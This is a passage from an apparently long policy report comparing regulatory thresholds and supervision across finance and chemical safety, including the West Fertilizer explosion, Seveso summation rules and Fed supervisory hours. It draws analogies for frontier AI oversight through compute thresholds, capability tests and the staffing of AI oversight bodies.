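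The burden of proof also affects speed. The council took 17 months to designate MetLife after notifying it, and the designation lasted only 15 months. The Commission had to decide on ByteDance within 45 working days, and a court refused to suspend the company's duties while it sued. A purely automatic line is faster still because no official has to decide anything. But designation can be quicker when a new kind of firm becomes dangerous. The Commission could investigate cloud services under the existing law, whereas a threshold that missed them would have to be amended.

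Designation is harder for firms to plan for than a fixed line. MetLife did not know it was under review until the last stage, and the council designated it before anyone knew what the new standards would require. The council published its criteria, but they were less helpful because it kept rewriting them. Legislators also move fixed lines, as Congress did for banks in 2018, but less often.

A bright line also leaves less to dispute in court, although companies can still contest what to count. Apple challenged the Commission's decision to treat its app stores on five kinds of device as one service. Each store would have fewer users if counted separately. The General Court dismissed the challenge in July 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Loses EU Fight Over App Store Gatekeeper Label* (2026).

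But litigation has some value. MetLife's lawsuit showed that regulators had warned of losses without estimating them. If Congress had covered insurers by asset size alone, MetLife could not have avoided regulation by showing that collateral protected its creditors.

Political pressure can distort designation in either direction. Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that designation could become "a weapon for an activist Council" to punish companies (SEC, 2025). Officials can also protect a company by never putting it to a vote. This is harder to detect, because the company has no reason to sue and the public may never learn that the council considered it. Banks can lobby for a higher asset threshold, but lawmakers must change it openly and for every bank of that size.

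The clearest advantage of designation is that it is harder to avoid than a fixed threshold. To escape it, a company has to persuade regulators that it has become less dangerous, as GE Capital did, rather than just stay below a number. This works only if firms believe that regulators will use the power. The council last designated a company in 2014, so an insurer today has little reason to change its business to avoid designation.

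Section 113's worst failure is that nothing happens unless officials act and can prove their case. A rebuttable presumption avoids this. If Congress had presumed that nonbanks with large amounts of short-term debt were a threat, the council's reluctance would have mattered less, and a safe company could still have rebutted the presumption. A presumption works best when the indicator is closely linked to the harm. ByteDance's worldwide market value is only loosely linked to its influence in Europe, and the weaker the link, the harder it is to justify demanding such strong evidence from the company.

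## Hazard quantities in chemical safety law

Chemical safety law sorts sites by how much dangerous material they hold, whatever the size of the firm. A family business with a large ammonia tank can have the same duties as a multinational with an identical one. The quantity held is a more direct indicator of potential harm than those used in banking law. The weight of chlorine in a tank largely determines how far a poisonous cloud could spread, while a bank's total assets are only a rough guide to the damage its failure would do.

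However, this approach depends on a list of substances, and any amount of a substance left off the list can go unregulated. In 2013, fertiliser that was on neither of the two main federal lists exploded at a warehouse in West, a small city in Texas, killing 15 people.

### Threshold quantities in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its Process Safety Management standard, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public through its Risk Management Program. Each agency gives every substance on its list a threshold quantity, the weight at which duties begin. EPA's list has 140 substances, according to *RMP Program 3*, a guide from the Asmark Institute, a trade body.

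DOE (1996), a US Department of Energy handbook, sets the two American lists side by side. The table adds the two-tier thresholds of the EU's Seveso III Directive.

| Substance | OSHA | EPA | EU lower tier | EU upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1,500 lb (0.7 tonnes) | 2,500 lb (1.1 tonnes) | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Anhydrous (water-free) ammonia | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
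| Bromine | 1,500 lb (0.7 tonnes) | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | 20 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Ammonium nitrate, standard fertiliser grade | Not listed | Not listed | 1,250 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

EPA's thresholds for chlorine and bromine are higher than OSHA's. This fits the agencies' different purposes, because a small leak can hurt the nearby workers OSHA protects, while it usually takes a larger one to reach the people EPA's rule protects outside the facility.

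A threshold based on weight still needs rules about what to count. In 2015 OSHA issued a policy on how concentrated a chemical must be to count towards its threshold, then replaced it a year later (OSHA, 2016). Both agencies also apply the threshold to a "process" rather than a whole site. Two tanks that each hold 8,000 pounds of ammonia count as one process if a single accident could involve both, and together they exceed the threshold. If they are far enough apart, they count as separate processes and each falls below it.

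EPA then sorts the covered processes into three levels. EPA's *Applicability of Program Levels* bases them on the potential effect on the public and the effort needed to prevent accidents:

- Program 1 contains processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public, and which have had no accident with specified effects off the site in the past five years.
- Program 2 contains covered processes that fit neither of the other levels.
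- Program 3 contains processes that do not qualify for Program 1 and either come under OSHA's standard or belong to one of ten industries, such as oil refining.

### Adding up fractions in Europe

The Seveso III Directive takes its name from an Italian town near the site of a toxic release in 1976. It counts everything on a site, and each substance has one threshold for the lower tier and another for the upper tier. A site can also enter a tier without reaching the threshold for any single substance. The regulator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the fractions:

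q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the amount on site and Q is the threshold for that substance. The site is in the tier if the total is 1 or more.

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower-tier threshold for each substance, but the directive still covers it because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is above 1. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site stays in the lower tier.

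The thresholds determine how much each substance counts toward a combined total. In the lower-tier sum, a tonne of chlorine counts as much as five tonnes of ammonia. Regulators add up health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards separately, because a poisonous gas and a polluting liquid do different kinds of harm.

OSHA compares each toxic chemical only with its own threshold. A process with 1,400 pounds of chlorine and 9,000 pounds of ammonia would fall outside its standard, even though the two amounts, as fractions of their thresholds, add up to 1.83. The European rule adds these fractions together, so a firm cannot avoid regulation by holding moderate amounts of several dangerous chemicals. But the European thresholds are much higher, so a site could hold five tonnes of chlorine and nothing else without entering even the lower tier.

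### Avoiding the thresholds

Firms have a reason to keep their stock just below a threshold. Global banks can lower their scores for systemic importance by shrinking for a few days at the end of the year, but a temporary reduction like this would not work under the Seveso Directive. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2016), the directive makes no exception for sites that exceed a threshold only briefly. A site that usually holds 8 tonnes of chlorine can come under the directive if it holds 12 tonnes for a week.

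A firm that wants to stay outside the directive must therefore keep less chlorine on site all year, which is partly what regulators want. If a site cuts its stock from 12 tonnes to 9, its worst possible leak shrinks by a quarter. But some of the danger may move to transport and unloading. If the site uses 36 tonnes a month, it needs at least four deliveries instead of three, and each one brings another lorry through the area and another chance of a leak. Bunching just below a chemical threshold is therefore less troubling than bunching below an asset threshold, as long as firms reduce their stock rather than spread it across more sites.

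### What covered firms must do

The main duty under OSHA's standard is a process hazard analysis, in which the firm works out how equipment could fail or people could make mistakes, what would happen next, and which safeguards would prevent it. The firm must also carry out a safety review, called management of change, before it alters its equipment, chemicals or procedures. It must train workers, maintain equipment, investigate incidents and audit its own compliance at least every three years. The headings in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) list nearly the same duties for EPA's Program 3.

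EPA also requires a risk management plan, which the firm must update at least every five years. The plan describes the worst-case release, some less extreme accidents and the site's accident history. Program 2 sites have a simpler prevention programme with a hazard review but no formal management of change.

In Europe, lower-tier sites must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also submit a safety report showing that the operator has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. They must have an emergency plan and give local authorities the information needed to plan for emergencies outside the site.

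Most of the relief in these systems depends on the hazard or the type of business. Program 1 duties are light because a release is not expected to reach the public, so companies of any size can benefit. Seveso is closer to proportionality in banking because a site's safety management system should match the complexity of its organisation as well as its hazards. A small operator may need fewer committees and documents, but it must still control the same dangers. OSHA's standard also exempts retail facilities, an exemption that mattered at West.

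### The West Fertilizer explosion

The fullest account of the accident is *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. West had about 2,800 people. One family owned both the fertiliser company and a grain business on the same site. The company stored, mixed and sold fertiliser and other supplies to local farmers, but manufactured nothing.

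In April 2013 the company's fertiliser building held 40 to 60 US tons of ammonium nitrate, and a railcar on site held another 100 tons. Ammonium nitrate does not burn, but it feeds fires and can explode when heated or contaminated. The company kept it in plywood bins inside a wooden-framed building from 1961, near stocks of seed. Two tanks nearby held 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia.

On the evening of 17 April the building caught fire, and about 30 tons of the ammonium nitrate detonated at around 7:51 pm. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. It also damaged homes, schools, a nursing home and the ammonia tanks, and the board warned that a stronger blast could have released the ammonia into the neighbourhood. When the board reported in January 2016, investigators were still considering faulty wiring, an electric golf cart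 and arson as possible causes of the fire.

The town had grown towards the warehouse, and by 2013 a school stood little more than 200 feet from the company's boundary. Such locations were common. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported the board's finding that 83% of the 40 Texas sites still storing this fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

The board's lead investigator said in Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016) that the responders' training and reference materials did not adequately explain that ammonium nitrate could detonate in a fire. The board also faulted the company's insurer for failing to carry out safety inspections or provide enough cover. This fits Kaplow's point that lawsuits do little to deter firms that could never pay.

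### How the federal rules missed the danger

EPA's programme covers toxic and flammable substances. Ammonium nitrate is an oxidiser, a material that helps other things burn, so it falls outside both groups. OSHA's *Appendix A to § 1910.119*, the list for its standard, also omits ammonium nitrate, though it includes the related oxidisers ammonium perchlorate and ammonium permanganate, each with a threshold of 7,500 pounds.

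Both lists did include the company's ammonia. Its stock of 34,000 pounds was more than three times the threshold, but the company was exempt from OSHA's standard as a retailer. OSHA originally meant the exemption for businesses that sell chemicals in small packages or amounts, such as petrol stations. It later extended the exemption to any facility that earned more than half its income from selling hazardous chemicals directly to end users, including farmers who bought fertiliser by the truckload.

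The retail exemption also weakened EPA's rules. A process covered by OSHA's standard goes into EPA's Program 3 unless it qualifies for Program 1. Because OSHA exempted the company, EPA put its ammonia in Program 2, which has simpler prevention duties.

OSHA's explosives standard has provisions for storing ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but the board found that neither this standard nor the other OSHA and EPA rules dealt with the fertiliser adequately, according to The Synergist's *CSB* (2016).

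The board suggests that full OSHA coverage of the ammonia might have helped. The company would have had to study the position of its tanks, which could have drawn attention to the ammonium nitrate nearby and then to the risk of an explosion. This is possible, but it would have taken luck at several steps. The company already had to review the hazards of its ammonia under Program 2, and that did not lead it to make the ammonium nitrate safe. Listing ammonium nitrate is more promising, because the company would then have had to analyse the chemical's hazards directly and follow recognised engineering standards for storing it.

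Listing more substances would not be enough if the thresholds were too high. The Seveso rules list ammonium nitrate, but they would probably not have covered West either. The company had up to 160 US tons (about 145 tonnes). If the fertiliser met European standards, the lower-tier sum with the ammonia would have been about 145/1,250 + 15/50 = 0.42. The directive would cover such a site only if the fertiliser failed those standards, because the threshold would then be 10 tonnes.

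Seveso also has general categories for substances it does not name, which reduces the risk of omitting one by accident. The category for oxidising solids has a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, which West would have exceeded. But the specific entries for ammonium nitrate take precedence, and the one for standard fertiliser has a threshold of 1,250 tonnes, so naming the substance made the rule weaker in this case.

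### What changed after West

President Obama responded in August 2013 with Executive Order 13650. The order directed EPA to review which hazards its programme covered and to expand it to address any others, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017). EPA issued new rules in 2017 but did not add ammonium nitrate to its list.

OSHA narrowed the retail exemption in July 2015. The fertiliser industry estimated that more than 3,800 facilities would lose the exemption for their ammonia. A federal appeals court struck down the change in September 2016 because OSHA had not gone through the required public rulemaking. The change would not have added ammonium nitrate to the list of covered chemicals.

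The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA consider adding ammonium nitrate to its list of hazardous chemicals, but the board can only investigate and advise. Its web page on the accident, *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016), still listed all 19 of its recommendations as open in a copy archived in January 2017. Texas, meanwhile, adopted new rules for fertiliser storage.

EPA's programme has since changed direction with each administration. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the 2017 requirements never took effect. The agency removed or modified some of them in 2019, restored many in 2024 and proposed to cut them back again in February 2026.

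The 2024 rule requires some refineries and chemical manufacturers to study whether they could switch to safer technology. The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) explains that the new proposal would require this study only for new Program 3 processes, but in any industry. EPA would also stop requiring firms to give the public information about their chemical hazards on request. It would either abolish compulsory outside audits or limit them to sites with two reportable accidents in five years. EPA expects the changes to save firms about $235 million to $242 million a year.

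To support the proposal, EPA notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule (Holland & Knight, *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, 2026). This weakens the claim that the old rules were failing, but two years' totals cannot show why accidents fell or whether stricter rules would have reduced them further. The count also excludes ammonium nitrate explosions unless they cause a release of a substance on EPA's list, so it is little evidence about the type of danger that EPA missed at West.

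Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) described the rule as still a proposal on 7 August 2026. EPA had expected to finish it late in the year. If EPA does not finish it in time, most of the 2024 duties will start on 10 May 2027, and changes to the risk management plans will follow a year later, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). The dispute is mainly about what covered sites must do, so neither outcome would close the gap for ammonium nitrate.

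### A threshold quantity for AI

The closest AI equivalent of a hazard quantity would be a measure of how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or its developer lost control of it. Frontier AI laws instead use training compute, which is a less direct measure. A tonne of chlorine is equally poisonous whoever made it, so a regulator can estimate from the weight alone how large an area a leak might endanger. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different capabilities, because their developers used different data and methods.

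Manufacturers make chlorine by passing electricity through salt water. Using a compute threshold to regulate AI is a little like regulating a chlorine plant by its electricity use. More electricity usually means more chlorine, but an efficient plant makes more from the same supply, and electricity use doesn't measure how much chlorine is in the tanks at any given time.

Efficiency also changes much faster in AI. As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models, whereas the quantity of chlorine that OSHA set as its threshold in 1992 is as toxic now as it was then.

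The summation rule does not work well for training compute either. If a developer trains one model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another with 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 times the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. But the two models do not combine into a stronger one the way two leaking tanks can produce a larger cloud. Adding makes more sense for the computing power used to run models, because more of it lets more copies work at once.

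A chemical firm can also reduce its hazard by storing less of a dangerous substance. Keeping fewer copies of a model helps a developer much less, since a thief needs only one copy and can then make more.

Tests of dangerous capabilities would come closer to measuring the hazard itself. A regulator could set one threshold for how much a model helps a novice make a toxin, and another for how often it breaks into a realistic computer network on its own. But the results depend on the tools testers use and the effort they put in, so they are less consistent than measurements of a chemical's weight.

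A set of tests can be incomplete in the same way as a list of chemicals. If regulators tested only for help with biological weapons and hacking, they could miss a model that was unusually good at manipulating people. A compute threshold applies whether or not anyone has named the danger, so it can require a developer to search for hazards that regulators have not yet thought to list.

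## How supervisors divide their attention

Two firms in the same tier have the same formal duties, but examiners may watch one of them all year and visit the other every eighteen months. Supervisory intensity is the staff time and scrutiny a regulator gives a firm, as distinct from the rules that apply to it. It matters a great deal for risk governance because a regulator can check a capital ratio from a form, but has to interview people and read minutes to learn whether a risk committee ever challenges anyone.

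### The Federal Reserve's portfolios

The Federal Reserve sorts the firms it oversees into portfolios, each with its own supervisory programme. The table uses end-2025 figures from the Fed's *Supervisory Developments*. A finding is a confidential written demand that a firm fix a deficiency.

| Portfolio | Firms | Total assets | Open findings | Findings per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks of global systemic importance | 8 | $16.7 trillion | 121 | 15 |
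| Other US firms with $100 billion or more | 16 | $5.2 trillion | 162 | 10 |
| Foreign banks with $100 billion or more in US assets | 17 | $4.5 trillion | 174 | 10 |
| US regional banks, $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | $3.1 trillion | 154 | 1.6 |
| Community banks, under $10 billion | 3,316 | $3.1 trillion | 1,007 | 0.3 |

The average firm in the top row has about fifty times as many open findings as the average community bank, but over two thousand times the assets. Findings are only a rough measure of supervisors' attention, since they also depend on how many problems a firm has.

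Examiners continuously monitor firms with $100 billion or more in assets and usually examine them several times a year. They examine smaller banks less often. In October 2026 the Fed updated its guidance so that state-chartered banks it supervises can qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12 if they have less than $6 billion in assets. The previous limit was $3 billion. The banks must also have ample capital, good ratings and no outstanding enforcement order, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

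The Fed directly supervises just 647 banks in its community portfolio. For the other firms in the portfolio, it oversees the parent company while another federal agency examines the bank, so a firm that gets few hours from the Fed may get more from that agency.

### The ECB's significance test

In the euro area, a bank's size helps determine which authority supervises it. The ECB directly supervises banks that are "significant" under the 2013 regulation that created the shared supervisory system, and national authorities supervise the rest under the ECB's oversight. A bank is significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets, if it has more than €5 billion in assets and they exceed 20% of its country's GDP, if it is one of the three most significant banks in its country, or if it has received aid from the euro area's rescue funds. The ECB can also classify a bank as significant because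 of its cross-border business.

A bank with €6 billion in assets would therefore qualify in a country with a GDP of €25 billion, because its assets equal 24% of GDP, while a €25 billion bank in Germany normally would not. The test covers just over 110 banks, which hold more than four fifths of the area's bank assets. National authorities supervise the remaining 2,000 or so. Joint teams of ECB and national staff examine each significant bank.

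The ECB can take over direct supervision of a smaller bank if it thinks this is necessary to keep standards consistent. A bank that shrinks usually stays under direct supervision until it has met none of the criteria for three years in a row, which stops it from switching supervisors each time its balance sheet grows or shrinks.

### Large banks in small districts

European law requires supervisors to give extra attention to banks that are large for their country. American supervisors do something similar although no rule requires it, and economists have used this to measure the effects of that attention.

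Riskier banks get more supervision, so comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, a New York Fed paper revised in 2019, avoid this problem by using the Fed's twelve districts. The district boundaries date from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, and the largest banks in each district now differ greatly in size. In December 2014, the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank could therefore be among the largest in the St. Louis district but unremarkable in New York.

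The researchers first checked whether a bank's size rank within its district affects how much attention it gets, using records of the hours that Reserve Bank staff spent on individual firms from 2006 to 2014. After accounting for size, complexity, performance and supervisory ratings, they found that the largest banks in a district (the top five and any others close in size to the fifth) received two to three times as many hours as similar banks elsewhere. An earlier version of the work put the extra attention at only 15% to 50%, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), so the estimate is sensitive to method.

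They then matched each top-ranked bank, quarter by quarter from 1991 to 2014, with two similar banks in other districts. The top-ranked banks ranked 4.3 in their district on average, against 10.6 for their matches. The top-ranked banks' share of non-performing loans, on which borrowers have fallen behind, was roughly 15% to 25% lower, and their return on assets varied about 40% less from quarter to quarter. They grew no more slowly and earned no less, and their advantage was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

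Hirtle and colleagues could not include the largest banks, because no bank of similar size to one with $1 trillion in assets ranks in the middle of another district. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion. The results therefore cover banks below the threshold where the Fed's stricter categories now begin, and may not hold above it. Bank failures were too rare to analyze, so the study measures risk through loans and earnings. Some differences between the two groups are only weakly significant, and they are less clear in share prices than in the banks' accounts.

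The study also cannot identify what the examiners did that helped. They may have strengthened risk managers' position in arguments with the heads of lending, or passed on good practice from other banks. Alternatively, leading banks in small districts may have an advantage that the matching missed, such as weaker local competition, although the researchers matched banks on their share of local deposits.

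### How hours rise with size and risk

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, ask a wider question: given a fixed number of hours, which banks do supervisors favour, and what does that cost the others? They model the chance that a bank gets into distress the following year as:

Φ((r − γs) / σ)

Here r is the bank's own riskiness, s is the intensity of supervision, γ is how well supervision works, and σ is the size of random shocks. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. In the model, supervisors divide their hours among banks to minimize distress, giving some banks more weight than others.

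To estimate γ, the economists used three kinds of change in supervisory hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more, and more when it ranks near the top of its district. A small healthy bank also gets more in years when its examination is due. All three gave consistent results. Doubling a bank's hours cut its chance of severe stress (failure or a failing rating) by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already had one of the two worst ratings, the reduction was 8 points.

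Supervision also has economies of scale. A 10% larger bank needs only about 6% more resources for the same effect. At that rate, a bank ten times as large would need about four times the resources. In practice, supervisory hours rise in proportion to size, so the larger bank gets about ten times as many. Eisenbach and colleagues infer that supervisors care disproportionately about trouble at large banks. They find that supervisors respond to risk less than would be optimal in their model. Banks with the two worst ratings get more than three times the hours of the safest ones, but the response would be stronger if supervisors did not favour safe banks.

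After the 2008 crisis, the Fed increased its supervisory staff by roughly half and cut the share of attention going to smaller banks by about half. The model implies that risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. This average gives a small bank's failure the same weight as a large one's, and the economists say that judging the shift requires considering how much each failure would harm society. The estimates also depend on the assumption that supervisors allocate their time as the model describes. If they spend more hours on large banks out of habit, or because those banks have more paperwork, the estimates would overstate their concern about systemic risk.

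### What an hour is worth

Suppose a supervisor has 1,000 spare hours. It could double the time it spends on ten small banks that now get 100 hours each, or on one bank ten times as large that gets 1,000. If doubling the hours cuts any bank's chance of severe stress by 2.3 percentage points, the first choice prevents 0.23 cases a year on average and the second prevents 0.023. The second choice is better only if the large bank's distress would do more than ten times as much damage as a small bank's, which means damage must grow faster than size. Many regulators believe it does, because a large bank's failure can spread to others. On that view, the Fed's shift after 2008 could be right even though it raised the number of banks in trouble.

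This calculation treats each bank's size as fixed. If a bank doubles in size in a year, its supervisory team needs about 50% more hours to keep up, based on Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate. Staffing plans rarely change that fast, and supervisors can see growth as a sign of success. Hirtle and colleagues found that fast-growing banks received fewer hours than others of similar size and type, though the link was no longer significant once they controlled for the other variables in their analysis, including supervisory ratings.

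Moving a bank between supervisory portfolios also causes delay. When a bank crosses $100 billion in assets, it gets a new team, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2021, and the new examiners need time to learn the business just when it is changing most. Assigning the new team earlier, based on the bank's expected size in a year, could reduce the delay but would take those examiners away from another bank.

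A single bank failure is poor evidence that supervisors chose badly. Liberty Street Economics points out that a prudent bank with good supervisors can still fail through bad luck. Internal records of what examiners knew and when are better evidence, which is why the reviews of Silicon Valley Bank relied on them.

### Fewer staff and narrower priorities

In October 2025 Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink to about 350 people by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) compares this with nearly 500 authorised posts, though some of those may have been vacant. Barr, her predecessor, said the cuts would "erode supervisors' ability to be forward-looking", according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*.

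The effect of this cut cannot be predicted from the research on hours, because Hirtle and colleagues counted only hours at the regional Reserve Banks, which carry out the examinations. The division works for the Board in Washington. Having fewer people there could delay decisions on what examiners find, or speed them up if there are fewer layers of approval.

Bowman has also changed what examiners look for. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) describes an October 2025 statement of principles that tells examiners to focus on deficiencies that seriously threaten a firm's safety, rather than on faults in procedure and documentation. In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing every open safety finding, and it has closed or downgraded some that did not fit the principles. It also stopped putting nearly all large banks through the same annual reviews and now uses smaller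 reviews for selected groups.

These changes give examiners more time for serious risks, which is the sensible response to a shortage of examiners. But weak risk governance often looks like a procedural problem until it causes a loss. A missing risk officer or an incomplete set of limits costs a bank nothing in a good year. The agencies have also proposed that a bank's management rating alone should no longer be able to determine its overall rating, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). If they adopt this, examiners will have less leverage over a badly run bank that is still profitable.

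The planned move from twelve districts to five regions would cut the number of top-five places from sixty to twenty-five, so some banks that now get extra hours might lose them. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the district system raises average distress, partly because some districts have greater staff shortages than others. Larger regions could even this out, but only if staff move to where they are most needed. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader reports, however, that examiners will keep their current locations and banks. Bowman also wants to treat more banks above $10 billion as community banks if their business is simple.

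### The capacity of AI oversight bodies

Bodies that oversee frontier AI developers have far fewer firms to watch than the Fed does, and far fewer staff. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers and test their models. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, though many of them work on research, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act.

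The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements and has had no power to compel developers to take part. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Under California's law, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Neither state's law sets a minimum number of staff.

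The table shows roughly how many developers each body could examine in depth if one examination occupied ten specialists for a year, including people who test models, check security and study how the developer makes decisions. The staff numbers in the second column are also assumptions. The federal center's number is based on spending $2.5 million of a $10 million budget on computing and the rest on staff at $250,000 each.

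| Body | Specialists available | Developers examined in depth each year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 40 | 4 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 30 | 3 |
| New York's office | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 5 | None |

Teams of five would double the first three results and let California examine one developer. If the rules covered ten developers, the EU AI Office could examine them all in two and a half years with teams of ten. That interval might be adequate for a stable community bank, but an AI developer can release several new models in that time, and examining the first may reveal little about the last.

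Supervisors would gain more from sharing work than from a modest increase in staff. The Fed already relies on other agencies' examinations where it can, and AI supervisors could do the same because developers sell largely the same models in the EU, New York and California. One supervisor could test whether a model helps users develop biological weapons while another examined the developer's security, provided the law let them exchange confidential results.

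Without such sharing, a body that can examine only four developers has to rely mostly on written reports from a fifth. Reports can alert it to an incident, but they mainly cover risks that the developer has looked for and chosen to describe. A small developer that suddenly trains a much more capable model is likely to be supervised mostly through reports, because the body will probably have assigned its specialists to the firms that were largest when it planned the year.

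## Personal accountability rules for senior managers

An examiner with little time can learn more from a firm if each part of it has one accountable executive. Before the 2008 crisis, large British banks often spread decisions across committees, and regulators afterwards struggled to show that any one person was to blame. According to Mondaq's *UK SMCR Reform* (2025), the Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of a 2013 parliamentary report, *Changing Banking for Good*, which criticised the system then used to approve individuals. The regime first applied to banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

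The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has three parts. A regulator must approve people in the most senior roles before they start. Firms must certify every year that other staff whose jobs could let them do serious harm are fit for those jobs. Conduct rules, such as the duty to act with integrity, apply to almost everyone at a firm.

### The three tiers

Banks and insurers answer to both the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Many smaller businesses, such as brokers, fund managers and consumer lenders, answer only to the FCA, which sorts them into three tiers. The lowest tier, "limited scope", depends on the type of business and includes, according to the FCA, firms whose main business is not regulated and some consumer credit firms. Of the rest, the largest are "enhanced" firms and the others are "core" firms.

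| Duty | Limited scope | Core | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the conduct rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get approval for senior managers and write a statement of what each is responsible for | Yes, for few roles | Yes | Yes, for more roles |
| Certify other key staff every year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give senior managers certain responsibilities set by the FCA | No | Up to six for a UK firm | A longer list |
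| Keep a map of who is responsible for what | No | No | Yes |
| Have a handover procedure for new senior managers | No | No | Yes |
| Put a senior manager in charge of every activity | No | No | Yes |

The six responsibilities at core firms include preventing financial crime and protecting clients' money. Enhanced firms must also assign responsibility for such things as stress tests and the independence of the risk function.

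The last duty in the table requires an enhanced firm to look for responsibilities it has not assigned to anyone. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) explains that these would fall to the chief executive by default. The FCA wants firms to assign each one expressly and with thought, because a chief executive is unlikely to be managing a problem they don't know about.

A firm enters the enhanced tier if it meets any one of several criteria. The table shows the criteria that have changed or may soon change. Its last column comes from an October 2026 proposal. The first three figures are three-year averages.

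| Indicator | Until July 2026 | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets under management | £50 billion | £65 billion | £100 billion |
| Yearly revenue of intermediaries, such as brokers | £35 million | £45 million | £75 million |
| Yearly revenue from consumer lending | £100 million | £130 million | £200 million |
| Balance sheet of certain investment firms | £530 million | £530 million | £750 million, as a three-year average |

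Non-bank mortgage lenders with at least 10,000 regulated mortgages outstanding also qualify, as do firms that hold very large amounts of clients' money or assets. About 550 firms were classed as enhanced before the July change, according to Kroll's *SMCR reforms and impact on solo and dual regulated firms*.

Growing firms enter the enhanced tier late. A fund manager whose assets rose from £20 billion to £50 billion and then £100 billion would have an average of £57 billion, below the current £65 billion threshold. Even after its average crossed the threshold, it would have another year before the enhanced duties applied. The FCA can also designate smaller firms for these duties case by case.

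### Duties that apply at any size

The conduct rules are the same in every tier. One of them requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulator's rules. Under a related legal duty, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule and the manager was responsible for that area at the time but failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

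This duty needs no size threshold because what counts as reasonable already depends on the firm. The head of a five-person brokerage might meet it by reading the client files herself. At an insurer with 10,000 staff, the same duty might call for a competent deputy, regular reports and evidence that the manager asked questions about them. The duty also places little burden on an honest and careful manager, and customers need protection from dishonest advisers at firms of any size.

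### Australia and Ireland

Under Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, a firm's size mainly determines how much it must document. The regime replaced an earlier one for banks in March 2024 and expanded to insurers and pension trustees a year later. Every firm it covers must register its "accountable persons" with the regulators. Those people must act with honesty, care and diligence and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain laws. Firms above a threshold must also file a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. When the regime expanded to insurers, the asset thresholds were A$10 billion for banks and pension trustees, A$4 billion for life insurers and A$2 billion for general and health insurers.

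A bank that grows from A$9.9 billion to A$10.1 billion must therefore document more, but its executives' duties stay the same. The cliff effect is smaller than in the UK, where a firm entering the enhanced tier must also get approval for more people and assign more responsibilities.

Ireland's regime, which took effect in stages from December 2023, applies its rules more by type of business. The requirement to have responsibility maps covers banks, insurers and certain investment firms, while the conduct standards apply across the regulated financial sector.

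### Few penalties

British regulators have publicly penalised few senior managers under the regime. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him and a fine of £1.1 million over a misleading account of his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, paid £350,000 in 2024 for not telling the FCA about a tax penalty.

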